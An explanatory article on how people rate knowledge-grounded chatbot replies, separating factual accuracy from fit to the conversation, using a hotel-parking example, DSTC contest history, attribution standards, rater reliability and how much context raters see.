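# Rating chatbot responses by hand: factual accuracy, fit to the conversation, and the reliability of crowd workers' scores

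## What the two ratings are and where they came from

Many chatbots answer questions from documents, such as a hotel's list of frequently asked questions, a company handbook or the pages that a web search returns. To evaluate the answers, researchers often ask people to rate each one from 1 to 5 for accuracy and again for appropriateness. Accuracy is how well a response agrees with the text it should be based on, and appropriateness is how naturally it follows from the conversation before it. Researchers collect the two ratings separately because a response can do well on one and badly on the other. The pair developed between 2017 and 2021, largely in the Dialog System Technology Challenges (DSTC), a series of public contests for dialogue systems. Researchers now apply similar ratings to large language models, the programs behind present-day chatbots.

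### How a chatbot answers from a document

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge-grounded Task-oriented Dialogue Modeling on Spoken Conversations Track at DSTC10*, give a simple example. A traveller wants an expensive hotel at Fisherman's Wharf in San Francisco. A human agent suggests the Suites at Fisherman's Wharf, and the traveller asks how much parking costs there. The agent finds the entry "Parking costs $25 per day" in the hotel's question list and tells the traveller that the hotel charges twenty-five dollars per day.

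The turns before the agent's reply are the dialogue context. The entry on parking is the reference document, which raters use to judge accuracy. Reference documents are often no longer than this one. The agent's own reply is a human reference response. Raters can score it alongside the chatbots' replies to the same turn, so that the chatbots' scores can be compared with a person's.

*Beyond Domain APIs* (Kim, Eric and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps a travel-booking chatbot takes to produce its own reply. The system first classifies the traveller's latest turn as one the booking database can handle, such as a request about areas or price ranges, or one that needs outside text. Parking charges are not in the database, so for a question about them the system compares the dialogue context with every snippet in its collection (938 in the paper's data) and picks the most relevant. A language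 model then writes the reply from the context and the chosen snippet.

Each step can fail in a different way. If the classifier misses the question about parking, the reply may carry on with the booking without answering it. If the system picks the wrong snippet, the reply can be fluent but give another hotel's price, such as the 14 pounds a day for parking at the Gonville Hotel in Cambridge, which is in the same collection. A language model can also give a wrong answer when it has the right snippet. In one of Kim and colleagues' sample conversations, the snippet was "Only street parking is available", but GPT-2, a small language model of the time, produced "Yes it does. Would you like me to make reservations for you?"

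Chatbots in 2026 go through much the same stages, but use the open web instead of a question list. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek from the decision to search, through the search queries, to the final response. The systems differed considerably even in how often they decided to search. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

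### Why one overall score hides the fault

The replies below, from four chatbots answering the traveller's question about parking, are hypothetical. So are the scores, but a careful rater could plausibly give them.

| Reply | Accuracy | Appropriateness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's $25 a day. Would you like me to book a room?" | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| "Parking costs $25 per day. Which part of the city would you like to stay in?" | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
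| "It's $14 a day. Would you like me to book a room?" | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| "It's $14 a day. Your table for six is booked for Friday." | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

The reply that asks about the part of the city gives the right price, but the traveller settled the location several turns ago. The reply that offers a room at a hotel with $14 parking reads as well as the best of the four, but the price is false, which nobody could tell from the conversation alone. Both replies have a mean rating of 3.5. From that number alone, a developer cannot tell whether to fix the choice of snippets or the follow-up questions. The hotel would care about the difference too, because a silly question wastes a few seconds of the traveller's time, while a false price may cause a quarrel at the front desk.

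An overall score is harder to interpret when raters give it themselves, because each rater decides privately how much a false price counts against a clumsy question. Studies still use such scores. In *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses*, ten anaesthesiologists scored chatbots' answers about sedation on a single five-point scale for "clinical appropriateness and accuracy", from "very inappropriate" to "highly appropriate". A middling mean on that scale could come from answers that were partly false, or from correct answers that did not suit the situation. An overall judgement can also disagree with separate ratings. In *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026), two annotators scored four systems on completeness, factual grounding and legal correctness, and also ranked the answers by preference. One system did best on the separate criteria,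 but a different one did best in the ranking. The researchers could not explain the difference because they had not measured which properties of the answers caused it.

Separate scores can move in opposite directions. Amani and colleagues took the prompts for which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had searched the web and reran them with search switched off. Without search, the completeness score fell from 3.47 to 3.30, while factuality rose from 3.29 to 3.41 and relevance from 3.72 to 3.85. The mean of the three hardly moved (3.49 with search, 3.52 without), so looking only at the mean would hide these changes. The scores came from an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score responses in place of a human rater. Such a judge can also rate naturalness and use of facts separately. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a prompt to get one score for how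 natural a reply sounds and another for whether it correctly uses the fact behind it.

An accuracy rating measures only whether a response agrees with the reference document. If the hotel raised its parking charge yesterday but didn't update its question list, "$25 a day" still earns a 5. Attribution is a stricter standard, which a response meets only if an identified source supports everything it states. "It's $25 a day, and the garage has chargers for electric cars" agrees with the snippet on the price but lacks attribution, because the snippet doesn't mention chargers. Unsupported additions are common. When Amani and colleagues broke chatbots' responses into single claims and looked for support in the pages the search had returned, they found none for upwards of 15 to 20 percent of the claims.

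### What goes into a score

The raters in the DSTC contests were crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks through online platforms. Researchers still commonly use them. For *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), researchers recruited 124 people through Prolific to rate conversations about films, and paid each £3.75 for a batch of ten, which took about 23 minutes. Each item a worker scores consists of one response and whatever the researchers show beside it. In the parking case, an item for the accuracy rating would contain the $14 reply and the snippet, and the worker would pick a whole number from 1 to 5.

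A single worker's rating is unreliable. Three workers might give the $14 reply a 1, a 2 and a 3 for accuracy, because one regards any wrong price as a total failure and another gives some credit for addressing parking at all. Researchers then record the mean, 2, which partly cancels out individual quirks. Averaging can make scores much more reliable. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters scored six chatbots' answers about diabetic kidney disease. The reliability of the accuracy scores, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.647 for a single rater and 0.902 for the mean of all five.

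Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different raters' scores distinguish between the same items. If every worker scores the $25 replies above the $14 replies, reliability is high. Validity is how well a score measures the quality it is named after, and high reliability does not guarantee it. Three hurried workers who skip the snippet might all give "It's $14 a day" a 5 for accuracy because it sounds confident. Their scores would agree perfectly but would measure confidence of tone instead of accuracy.

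Some habits of raters distort scores in ways that have names of their own:

- Severity is a rater's habit of scoring lower or higher than other raters whatever the item. A worker who takes a point off everything still ranks the parking replies correctly, but if that worker happens to get mostly one chatbot's replies, that chatbot will look worse than it is.
- The halo effect is the tendency of one overall impression to decide the scores on several separate questions. A worker who likes the friendly offer to book a room may raise the accuracy score along with the appropriateness score, and the two ratings then collapse back into one.

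A ceiling effect is the bunching of scores at the top of a scale, which hides differences between items. It would appear if all four chatbots had answered "$25 a day" and the workers had given each a 5 for accuracy. Something similar happened with expert raters in *A Comparison of a Customized Peripheral Artery Disease (PAD)-Specific Generative AI Chatbot*. For most questions, the median accuracy score was the top label, "completely accurate", whichever chatbot had answered, and the raters agreed with one another no more than expected by chance. When nearly all scores are at the top, the few lower ones may reflect little more than which raters happened to be strict.

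### From one score to two

In 2017 the sixth challenge, DSTC6, still used a single score. Hori and Hori (2017), in *End-to-end Conversation Modeling Track in DSTC6*, had systems imitate customer-service agents on Twitter and asked ten crowd workers to rate each reply from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("very good"), considering naturalness, informativeness and appropriateness together. Workers saw the dialogue context with the competing replies listed underneath. They had no reference document, so they would have missed a false parking price unless they happened to know the hotel. Hori and Hori observed that people preferred supportive, somewhat sympathetic replies, at times even over what the real agent had written, which suggests that tone strongly influenced the ratings.

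Earlier the same year, Ghazvininejad, Brockett and colleagues (2017) had already asked raters two questions in *A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model*. Their systems drew on customers' tips about restaurants and other businesses. Seven crowd workers compared each pair of replies, choosing first the one that fit the conversation better and then the one that was more informative about the place under discussion. One version of the system, trained to reproduce the tips themselves, beat the plain conversational system on informativeness by 0.522 to 0.478 but lost to it on appropriateness by 0.463 to 0.537. Both differences were statistically significant. Averaging the two scores gives a near tie of 0.49 to 0.51, which hides the trade-off.

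The contests followed two years later. *Dialog System Technology Challenge 7* (Yoshino, Hori and colleagues, 2019) reports that in DSTC7 three judges rated each response on two five-point scales, one for relevance to the last two turns of the conversation and one for how interesting and informative it was. This time the judges could also see a snippet of a web page. The organisers also entered a dummy system that always replied "I don't know what you mean." It scored a moderate 2.60 for relevance, but its 2.32 for interest was no better than the score for replies drawn at random.

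DSTC7 had already split the judgement before DSTC9, but its questions didn't cover whether a response was correct. A reply such as "It's $14 a day" is specific and sounds helpful, so it could do well on interest or informativeness even if it was wrong and the right snippet was in plain view. Kim and colleagues filled this gap in 2020 by asking workers which of two responses was more accurate with respect to the snippet and, in a separate task, which was more appropriate to the conversation. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The appropriateness question was useful because one system simply copied out the snippet, which is hard to fault on accuracy. Workers found GPT-2's replies more appropriate in 56 percent of the comparisons and the copied text in only 31 percent.

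Comparisons, however, do not show whether tied responses are equally good or equally bad. Workers could answer "not sure" in either case, so a tie between two parking replies might mean that both gave the price as $25 or that both gave it as $14. Scores from 1 to 5 distinguish these cases, and DSTC9 switched to them. Its contest report, *Beyond Domain APIs* (Kim, Eric and colleagues, 2021), which shares its main title with the earlier paper, describes two crowd tasks, one for accuracy and one for appropriateness. Three workers scored each item, and their scores were averaged. The appropriateness task left out the snippet so that workers would judge a reply's fit whether or not its facts were right. For the accuracy task, workers saw the snippet and, according to *Task-oriented Document-Grounded Dialog Systems by HLTPR@RWTH for DSTC9 and DSTC10* (2023), the conversation as well. The organisers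 averaged the two ratings for the official ranking. DSTC10 kept both ratings and their wording, and DSTC11 again rated accuracy and appropriateness separately in 2023.

Much of the current use of these ratings is in medicine. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people judged language models' answers to health questions. Accuracy was the most common criterion, and five-point scales were the most common numerical scales. The raters were mostly clinicians, usually in panels of five or fewer, whereas the contests had used crowd workers. *A Conversational Agent for Providing Personalized Preexposure Prophylaxis (PrEP) Support* describes the plan for a chatbot that advises on HIV-prevention medicine. Raters will score accuracy and suitable tone separately, and the chatbot's replies will be mixed,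 unlabelled, with real people's replies from Reddit.

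## Defining accuracy and appropriateness before anyone rates

Kim and colleagues define the accuracy rating of DSTC9 in a single sentence, which leaves much open to interpretation. Suppose a chatbot replies, "It's $25 a day, and the garage has chargers for electric cars", but the document gives only the price. One worker gives the reply a 5 because she sees nothing wrong in it, and another gives it a 3 because the document doesn't support half of it. They disagree about what "accurate" means, so the researcher learns nothing about the chatbot from the difference in their scores. "Appropriate" is at least as vague. Whoever runs the evaluation has to define both words in the instructions before the rating starts.

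### True, or supported by the document

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes factuality errors, which contradict real-world knowledge, from faithfulness errors, which depart from the text the model was working from. The two often occur together. If an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that says the regulator rejected it is both unfaithful and false. But a response that repeats an outdated parking price from its source is faithful and false, while one that mentions chargers the source leaves out is unfaithful and may be true.

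Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, also point out that a response can be unfaithful without being false, because a reader must be able to verify or infer everything in a faithful response from the document. They assume that a faithful response is never false, which holds only if the document is accurate.

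Evaluations of chatbots that answer from documents returned by a search, known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), usually check whether those documents support the answer. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), for example, defines faithfulness only by the retrieved text, excluding outside knowledge. This approach is practical because a crowd worker can check a hotel price against a snippet in seconds, but would have to ring the hotel to find out whether the snippet is still correct.

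Where false answers are dangerous and experts are available, a study can record both whether a statement is true and whether a source supports it. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts judged each statement in a response true or false. The study separately recorded whether the statement rested on a relevant passage, an irrelevant one, a source the model had generated itself, or nothing at all. When GPT-4o cited a relevant passage, 97.1 percent of its statements were true, so support was a good but imperfect guide to truth in that case.

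### Attribution as a strict standard

The most careful definition of support comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Its core is a test that anyone can apply: take the source P and the sentence s, and ask whether it is right to say "According to P, s". In full, a sentence is attributable to identified sources if it meets four conditions:

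1. The system supplies, along with the sentence, one or more parts P of some body of text.
2. A reader can tell what the sentence means in its context, which consists of the preceding conversation and the time.
3. Rewritten so that it makes sense without the conversation, the sentence is a declarative statement.
4. A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P," followed by the rewritten sentence.

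The rewriting matters because conversational replies are often incomplete on their own. "He was 25 years old" has to become "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" before anyone can check it. The source in this example gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date, so the reader must also subtract one from the other. Rashkin and colleagues allow some reasoning like this but list it among the hard cases. Another hard case is a total running time of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* films, which a reader must add up from three figures. A hotel chatbot that replies "$75 for three nights" raises the same difficulty, so the instructions should state whether simple arithmetic counts as support.

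Annotators answered yes or no for the whole response. The answer was no if the source didn't support every part, if the wording was misleading, or if the response changed even a slight detail. The definition does not cover whether the response is true, and Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate measure.

People may not apply so strict a rule even when researchers assume that they do. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four collections of machine-written summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Five language models judged each sentence separately, and the researchers combined the verdicts in two ways, by taking the minimum, which scores a summary by its worst sentence, and by taking the mean. The human labels tracked the mean more closely for all five models in two collections and for three of the five in the others. An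 annotator then checked sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had called faithful. Depending on the collection, between 50 and 89 percent of these were unsupported. The check covered only 78 sentences, and summaries are longer than most chatbot replies, but a rater who forgives one bad sentence in four will probably also forgive the error about the chargers.

The remedy is to state how much one unsupported statement should lower the score, or to have raters judge each statement before scoring the response. In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025), two annotators judged whether the text supported each statement fully, partially or not at all, and rated the response on a five-point scale.

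### The correct document or the retrieved one

When the search picks the wrong hotel's entry, the reply "It's $14 a day" matches that entry but contradicts the right hotel's entry.

In DSTC9, the workers saw the correct snippet, so they would have given this reply a low score. Rashkin and colleagues define the source as whatever the system supplies, so the reply could pass under their definition unless the entry named the other hotel and revealed the mistake.

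Rating a reply against the correct document tests the whole system, from search to wording. In DSTC9, the final human ranking closely followed the systems' success at picking the right snippet. Rating against the retrieved document tests only the last step, in which the language model turns a snippet into a reply. A developer with the budget for both can distinguish search faults from wording faults. A reply that scores badly against the correct document but well against the retrieved one suggests a fault in the search.

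However, the correct document has to exist, and someone has to identify it. This was easy in the contests because exactly one document was relevant to each question, according to *Task-oriented Document-Grounded Dialog Systems by HLTPR@RWTH for DSTC9 and DSTC10*. A chatbot that searches the web may find a dozen pages that answer the question equally well, or several that disagree.

### What the response leaves out

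*Adapting Document-Grounded Dialog Systems to Spoken Conversations using Data Augmentation* (Thulke, Daheim and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from DSTC10 in which a traveller asks whether the Taj Campton Place allows smoking. According to the document, the hotel has a designated smoking area. One of the paper's models replied that "smoking is allowed here", while another mentioned the designated area. The first reply doesn't contradict the document, but it could lead a guest to smoke in the bedroom.

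Rashkin and colleagues' instructions count a response as not fully attributable if it is missing important context, so they would probably mark this one down. *PICK* (Wilie, Xu and colleagues, 2023) marks down much smaller omissions. The third level of its four-point faithfulness scale covers responses that convey only part of the document. In its worked example, the user asks about a favourite song, and the document states that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo and moved to Memphis with his family when he was 13. The response gives both places and the age but gets the third level because it leaves out the family, so a rule like this rewards a chatbot for repeating the whole document.

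A separate completeness score avoids the problem. The two annotators in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* used a five-point completeness scale to rate whether a response fully answered the question and included all the relevant information. If there is no money for a third scale, it seems sensible to count an omission against accuracy only when it would mislead the person asking.

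### Responses that state no fact

"I don't know about that" contains nothing to compare with a document. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, gave such replies a category of their own in BEGIN, a collection of about 12,000 chatbot responses. Three annotators sorted each response into one of these categories:

- Fully attributable (23.5 percent): the document supports all the information in the response.
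- Not attributable (70.1 percent): the document fails to support at least some of the information, even if that information is true.
- Generic (6.4 percent): the response is vague enough to fit many conversations, such as "Hello there!"

Dziri and colleagues argue that a natural conversation needs acknowledgements and small talk, and that it is better for a chatbot to admit ignorance than to invent an answer. In a pilot, they tried to split the second category into unsupported additions, contradictions and off-topic statements, but gave up because the boundaries were too hard to draw. Agreement on the three broad categories was good (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7).

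Raters using a numerical scale must still score generic replies, and researchers have set very different rules for this. Wilie and colleagues put responses with "no verifiable knowledge content" at the second-lowest of their four levels, just above responses whose claims have no support. Nandwani and colleagues make the score depend on the document. A reply that no information is available gets the top mark for faithfulness if the document has none, and the bottom mark if the system missed the answer. Small talk in reply to small talk gets the middle mark. Their rule is more useful because it distinguishes correctly reporting that information is missing from failing to find it.

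A single response can also mix facts with other material, so Kamei, Shiono and colleagues (2024) labelled individual sentences in *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment*. Crowd workers answered up to three yes-or-no questions about each sentence: does it only express agreement or feedback, does it provide new information, and is everything in it the speaker's own opinion, experience or feeling? The answers sort sentences into agreement, suggestions, subjective remarks and objective information, and only objective information needs a fact check. The resulting dataset, DDFC, has 1,317 sentences across these four types. In the reply "It's $25 a day. Would you like me to book a room?", a rater would need to check only the price against the document.

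Exempting personal experience from fact-checking is risky when the speaker is a chatbot. DDFC includes a sentence, labeled as needing no check, in which the speaker says a few weeks of rest usually ease their low back pain. This is harmless from a person, but a chatbot has no back pain to report, and a reader might take the sentence as medical evidence. For a hotel chatbot, it would be safer to exempt greetings, offers and acknowledgements, and to treat "I parked there last week without any trouble" like any other claim.

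### When the document is a set of opinions

DSTC11 needed a new definition because its systems answered from customer reviews. *Task-Oriented Conversational Modeling with Subjective Knowledge Track in DSTC11* (Kim, Gella and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a traveller who asks whether the wifi at the Avalon Hotel is reliable. Two reviewers call it slow and one calls it fast. The answer "The wifi is slow" matches two of the reviews but leaves out the third.

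The organisers redefined accuracy as whether the response has the same proportion of positive and negative opinion as the reviews. For example, an accurate response about the Avalon would say that some customers complained of slow wifi but one found it fast. Workers marked the sentiment of each relevant review sentence before scoring the response, so they had to look at the balance of opinion first.

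The definition suits the task but is narrow. Read literally, it would give full marks to a reply that has the right balance of opinion but invents a detail, such as that the wifi fails every evening. It also differs from the definition of accuracy in the earlier contests, so the scores are not comparable. The human reference responses averaged 4.59 for accuracy in DSTC9, 3.58 in DSTC10 and 2.92 in DSTC11. The new definition may explain part of that drop, but not all of it, because DSTC10 still used the old wording.

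### What "appropriate" can cover

DSTC9 defined an appropriate response as one "naturally connected" to the conversation, and DSTC11 added that it should be fluent. *OpeNLGauge* (2025) defines appropriateness as the extent to which a response is "semantically and pragmatically appropriate" given the conversation. This definition is circular, and the paper acknowledges that the term can overlap with coherence and relevance. The word can cover at least four qualities: fluency, relevance to the topic, answering the question, and matching the conversation's style.

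Fluency is the easiest quality to separate from the others. The rating prompt in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* has separate scores for natural wording and for coherence, which is whether the response addresses the earlier conversation and stays on topic.

Staying on topic is also different from answering the question, although raters may easily confuse the two. In a conversation that Wilie and colleagues reproduce, someone asks how old the footballer Thierry Henry is. The chatbot replies that he is a retired French professional who played as a forward and now helps to coach Belgium. The reply is fluent, on topic and faithful to the document, but it doesn't answer the question, even though the document gives his date of birth.

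The conversations in DSTC10 were spoken, and Thulke and colleagues trained their system to talk like the human agents, with openings such as "yeah let me check that for you". It came third in the human evaluation, scoring 3.26 for appropriateness. The winning team scored 3.35, although its replies shared far fewer words with the human reference responses. Thulke and colleagues suggested that the workers may not have preferred spoken style, even though it should have fitted the conversations better.

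The evidence for that is weak. The winner also picked the right document more often (79 percent of the time, against 71 percent), so its replies were probably more to the point. The human reference responses were also colloquial, and they scored 3.48, higher than any system's. The later paper from the same group, *Task-oriented Document-Grounded Dialog Systems by HLTPR@RWTH for DSTC9 and DSTC10*, says that the definition of appropriateness does not make clear whether style counts, and leaves open whether a chatbot should imitate speech at all. The organisers could have settled whether style counts with one line in the instructions.

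It also helps to define the boundary between appropriateness and accuracy. Nandwani and colleagues told their annotators that faithfulness depends only on the document, not on the dialogue. If a traveller asks about pets and the chatbot replies with a correct statement about parking, the reply therefore gets full marks for faithfulness but not for relevance. However, their relevance instruction asks for a response that is appropriate and conveys nothing incorrect, so a false price would lower both scores.

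Raters also can't ignore the conversation entirely when they judge accuracy, since "Yes, they do" means nothing without the question. Nandwani and colleagues' formal definition requires a faithful response to follow from the document and the dialogue history together. The workable rule is to use the conversation to understand the response and the document to judge its accuracy. Without such a rule, the ratings are hard to interpret. The accuracy raters in DSTC9 and DSTC10 could see the conversation, and the same later paper notes that nobody knows whether they also marked down accurate replies that answered the wrong question.

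### One response under four definitions

An invented example shows how much the definition of accuracy matters. A traveller asks a chatbot what she should know about parking at her hotel. The correct document is the hotel's own entry, which says, "Parking costs $25 per day. Spaces are first come, first served." The system instead retrieves a travel site's page that gives the same price and mentions chargers for electric cars. The chatbot replies, "It's $25 a day, and the garage has chargers for electric cars." The chargers exist, but the hotel raised the price to $30 that morning.

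If a reply makes two statements, a partial-credit rule gives it a 5 when both are good, a 3 when one is, and a 1 when neither is. An all-or-nothing rule gives it a 5 when both are good and a 1 otherwise.

| Definition of accuracy | "$25 a day" | "has chargers" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True in the world, partial credit | False | True | 3 |
| Supported by the retrieved document, partial credit | Supported | Supported | 5 |
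| Supported by the correct document, all or nothing | Supported | Unsupported | 1 |
| Supported by the correct document, partial credit, one point off for a misleading omission | Supported | Unsupported | 2 |

The response loses a point under the last definition because the traveller may arrive late and find the garage full. None of the four scores is a mistake, so a published accuracy score means little without its definition. The last definition is a reasonable choice for testing a whole hotel chatbot, and it might be worded for raters as follows.

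To rate accuracy, raters should compare what the response states with the document. They should use the conversation only to work out what the response means, and should not use their own knowledge. They should ignore greetings, offers and questions.

- 5: The document supports every statement, and the response leaves out nothing that the traveller needs to avoid being misled.
- 4: The document supports the main statements, but a small detail is wrong or unsupported.
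- 3: The document supports one main statement but not another, or the response leaves out a condition that matters.
- 2: The response has both of the faults under 3, or the document supports only minor details, such as that the hotel charges by the day.
- 1: The document supports nothing that the response states.
- If the response says that it has no information, give a 5 if the document has none and a 1 if the document has the answer.
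- If the response states nothing that you could check, choose "no factual statement" instead of a score.

To rate appropriateness, raters should read the conversation and the response, and assume that everything in the response is true. They should not mark it down for being chatty or formal.

- 5: The response deals fully with the traveller's last turn, fits what came before and reads well.
- 4: It does so, but the wording is awkward or includes a needless remark.
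- 3: It deals with only part of what the traveller asked.
- 2: It is on topic but does not answer, or it asks about something already settled.
- 1: It makes no sense at this point, or part of it belongs to another conversation.

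## Deciding what each rater may see

The instructions above ask appropriateness raters to assume that everything in a response is true, which is hard to do with the document in view. A worker who has just read "Parking costs $25 per day" will probably score "It's $14 a day" lower because of the error, however well the reply fits the conversation. Hiding the document from these raters avoids this problem. The conversation can also influence raters, but they need it to understand short replies.

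### The screens in the DSTC contests

In DSTC9, the appropriateness screen showed only the conversation and the response, so a worker had no reason to mark down "It's $14 a day", even if the price was wrong. The accuracy screen also showed the correct snippet, which the worker compared with the response before choosing a score. Thulke and colleagues, who took part in DSTC10, report that it used the same arrangement.

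The contest results allow a rough check on whether hiding the document worked. *Task-oriented Document-Grounded Dialog Systems by HLTPR@RWTH for DSTC9 and DSTC10* measured the word overlap between the finalists' responses and the reference documents, and compared it with the human scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. In DSTC9, word overlap had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy but only 0.33 with appropriateness, as one would hope. In DSTC10, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.90, so appropriateness followed the document at least as closely as accuracy did, although the workers rating appropriateness couldn't see it.

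The most likely explanation is that the better systems in DSTC10 were better at everything. A system that picks the wrong snippet often answers a question that nobody asked, and a worker can notice this from the conversation alone. In DSTC9, success at picking the snippet correlated more strongly with appropriateness (0.94) than with accuracy (0.63). All these figures are based on at most twelve systems in DSTC9 and eight in DSTC10, so they could easily have been different. Still, hiding the document only stops raters from checking facts, and it can't make the two scores independent if the same systems do well on both.

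Workers rating appropriateness can also infer the facts from other responses on the same screen. In *What do others think?*, Zhao, Gella and colleagues (2023) had workers score answers based on customer reviews, and showed them all the systems' responses to a turn alongside the human reference response. If four replies give the price as $25 and one gives it as $14, a worker can guess which is wrong without seeing a document. Showing one response at a time avoids this, but the worker then has to reread the conversation for each one.

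### The objection to the accuracy screen

The workers who rated accuracy also saw the conversation, so their scores may partly reflect whether a response answered the question, as the RWTH researchers object. How much this matters depends on the document. An entry in a hotel's question list usually contains the answer and little else, so a reply that agrees with it will nearly always answer the question too. If the entry is about parking, a reply about pets would get a low accuracy score even from workers who hadn't seen the conversation, because the entry doesn't mention pets.

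Suppose the entry reads, "Parking costs $25 per day. Spaces are first come, first served." The traveller asks for the price, and the chatbot replies, "Spaces are first come, first served." One worker gives this a 5 because the document supports every word, while another gives it a 2 because the traveller still doesn't know the price. Longer documents make this problem worse because a chatbot can produce dozens of replies like this from a whole web page.

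One solution is to hide the conversation from raters and rewrite each response as a self-contained sentence, as in Rashkin and colleagues' definition of attribution. They suggest that language models might help raters with the rewriting. But a careless rewrite adds errors that the chatbot didn't make.

The alternative is to keep the conversation on the screen and train raters to ignore relevance, as Rashkin and colleagues did. They found this hard to teach because people instinctively judge quality as a whole, so they gave their annotators explicit instructions and several examples. The training seems to have worked. When a user asked in what era the British invasion in music happened, one system listed the bands that led it but gave no date, and the annotators still accepted the reply as fully supported. But these annotators had trained for the task and did it full-time. Crowd workers who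 spend a minute on each item may find it harder to ignore relevance.

### Understanding first, support second

Rashkin and colleagues also control when the source appears. The annotator first sees only the conversation and the response, and answers yes or no to whether all the information in the response is interpretable. If the answer is no, the item ends. Otherwise, the source appears, and the annotator answers whether it fully supports everything in the response. Annotators can also flag an item as unfit for rating, for example because the text is garbled or requires expert knowledge.

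Raters see the source second because people tend to forgive an ambiguous response, especially if the source supplies what is missing. One system, asked how the members of the band the Wildhearts met, replied only "ginger", which the annotators marked as uninterpretable. If they had seen an article about the band, they might have found someone called Ginger and pieced together an answer that the system never gave. Rashkin and colleagues report that hiding the source at this stage was crucial for getting strict judgements, but they give no figures for the difference it made.

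Asking two questions also helps to locate faults. Rashkin and colleagues tested several models on 200 questions from QReCC, a collection of question-and-answer conversations. A small model that had not been trained on QReCC gave an interpretable answer only 43 percent of the time, but the source supported 83 percent of those answers. A model of the same size that had been trained on it reached 99 and 88 percent, so the training mainly made the answers interpretable. If raters had answered a single question and counted uninterpretable answers as unsupported, the two models would have scored about 36 and 87 percent, and a developer could easily have mistaken the difference for a large gain in faithfulness.

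Five of the nine annotators judged each item. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was as follows:

| Material | Is it interpretable? | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| QReCC conversations | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia conversations | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| News summaries | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Descriptions of tables | 0.84 | 0.74 |

The annotators agreed less well with experts. Two of the researchers rated 50 items each from QReCC and the news summaries. For QReCC, alpha between annotators and experts was 0.54 on both questions. For the summaries, it was 0.61 on support but -0.04 on interpretability, which is no better than chance. The annotators were generally more lenient than the experts, even with the source hidden at first. In QReCC, most disagreements about support concerned names, for instance when the response gave a person's full name and the source used only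 part of it.

The procedure is fairly quick once annotators know it. The average time for a conversational item fell from 137 seconds at the start of the main study to 73 at the end. At the later speed, five annotators need about six minutes of paid work in total for each response.

It is much easier for a response to be interpretable than appropriate. "Which part of the city would you like to stay in?" is easy to understand even if the traveller answered it several turns ago. But a researcher could keep the same order and have raters score appropriateness on a five-point scale in the first stage.

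### How much of the conversation to show

Long conversations take time to read, so it is tempting to show raters only the last exchange. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, tested how this affects the ratings. They took 40 conversations from ReDial, a collection in which one person recommends films to another, and had workers judge the same responses on six different screens. The conversations were typically 10 or 11 utterances long. Every screen showed the current exchange, and some added other material:

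- nothing else
- three earlier utterances
- seven earlier utterances, which the researchers treated as the full context
- the user's first request, which a simple program found by looking for phrases such as "recommend me"
- a one-sentence statement of what the user wanted, written by the language model GPT-4
- a summary of the conversation so far, also by GPT-4.

Workers judged relevance (whether a recommended film met the user's stated preference) as yes or no, and usefulness on three levels. Only the usefulness raters saw the user's next utterance, and they saw it on every screen. The 78 workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Three workers answered each question about each response on each screen, which gave 1,440 labels.

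Workers rated more responses as relevant, and more as useful, when they saw only the current exchange than when they also saw earlier utterances. Siro and colleagues suggest that workers rate a response favourably when they have no evidence against it. They would do the same when the hotel chatbot asks which part of the city the traveller prefers, because without the earlier turns they can't know that the traveller has already chosen Fisherman's Wharf. Hiding earlier turns therefore favours chatbots that fail to use what the user has told them.

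The amount of context also affected agreement. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

| Added to the current exchange | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier utterances | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier utterances | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| User's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
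| GPT-4's statement of the user's wish | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4's summary | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The more of the conversation workers saw, the more they agreed on relevance. On usefulness, they agreed less when they saw seven earlier utterances than when they saw three, apparently because the evidence could conflict. For example, the recommender might repeat a film already mentioned, which looks like a mistake, but the user might then say they intended to watch it. Some workers based their ratings on the earlier conversation and others on the user's reaction.

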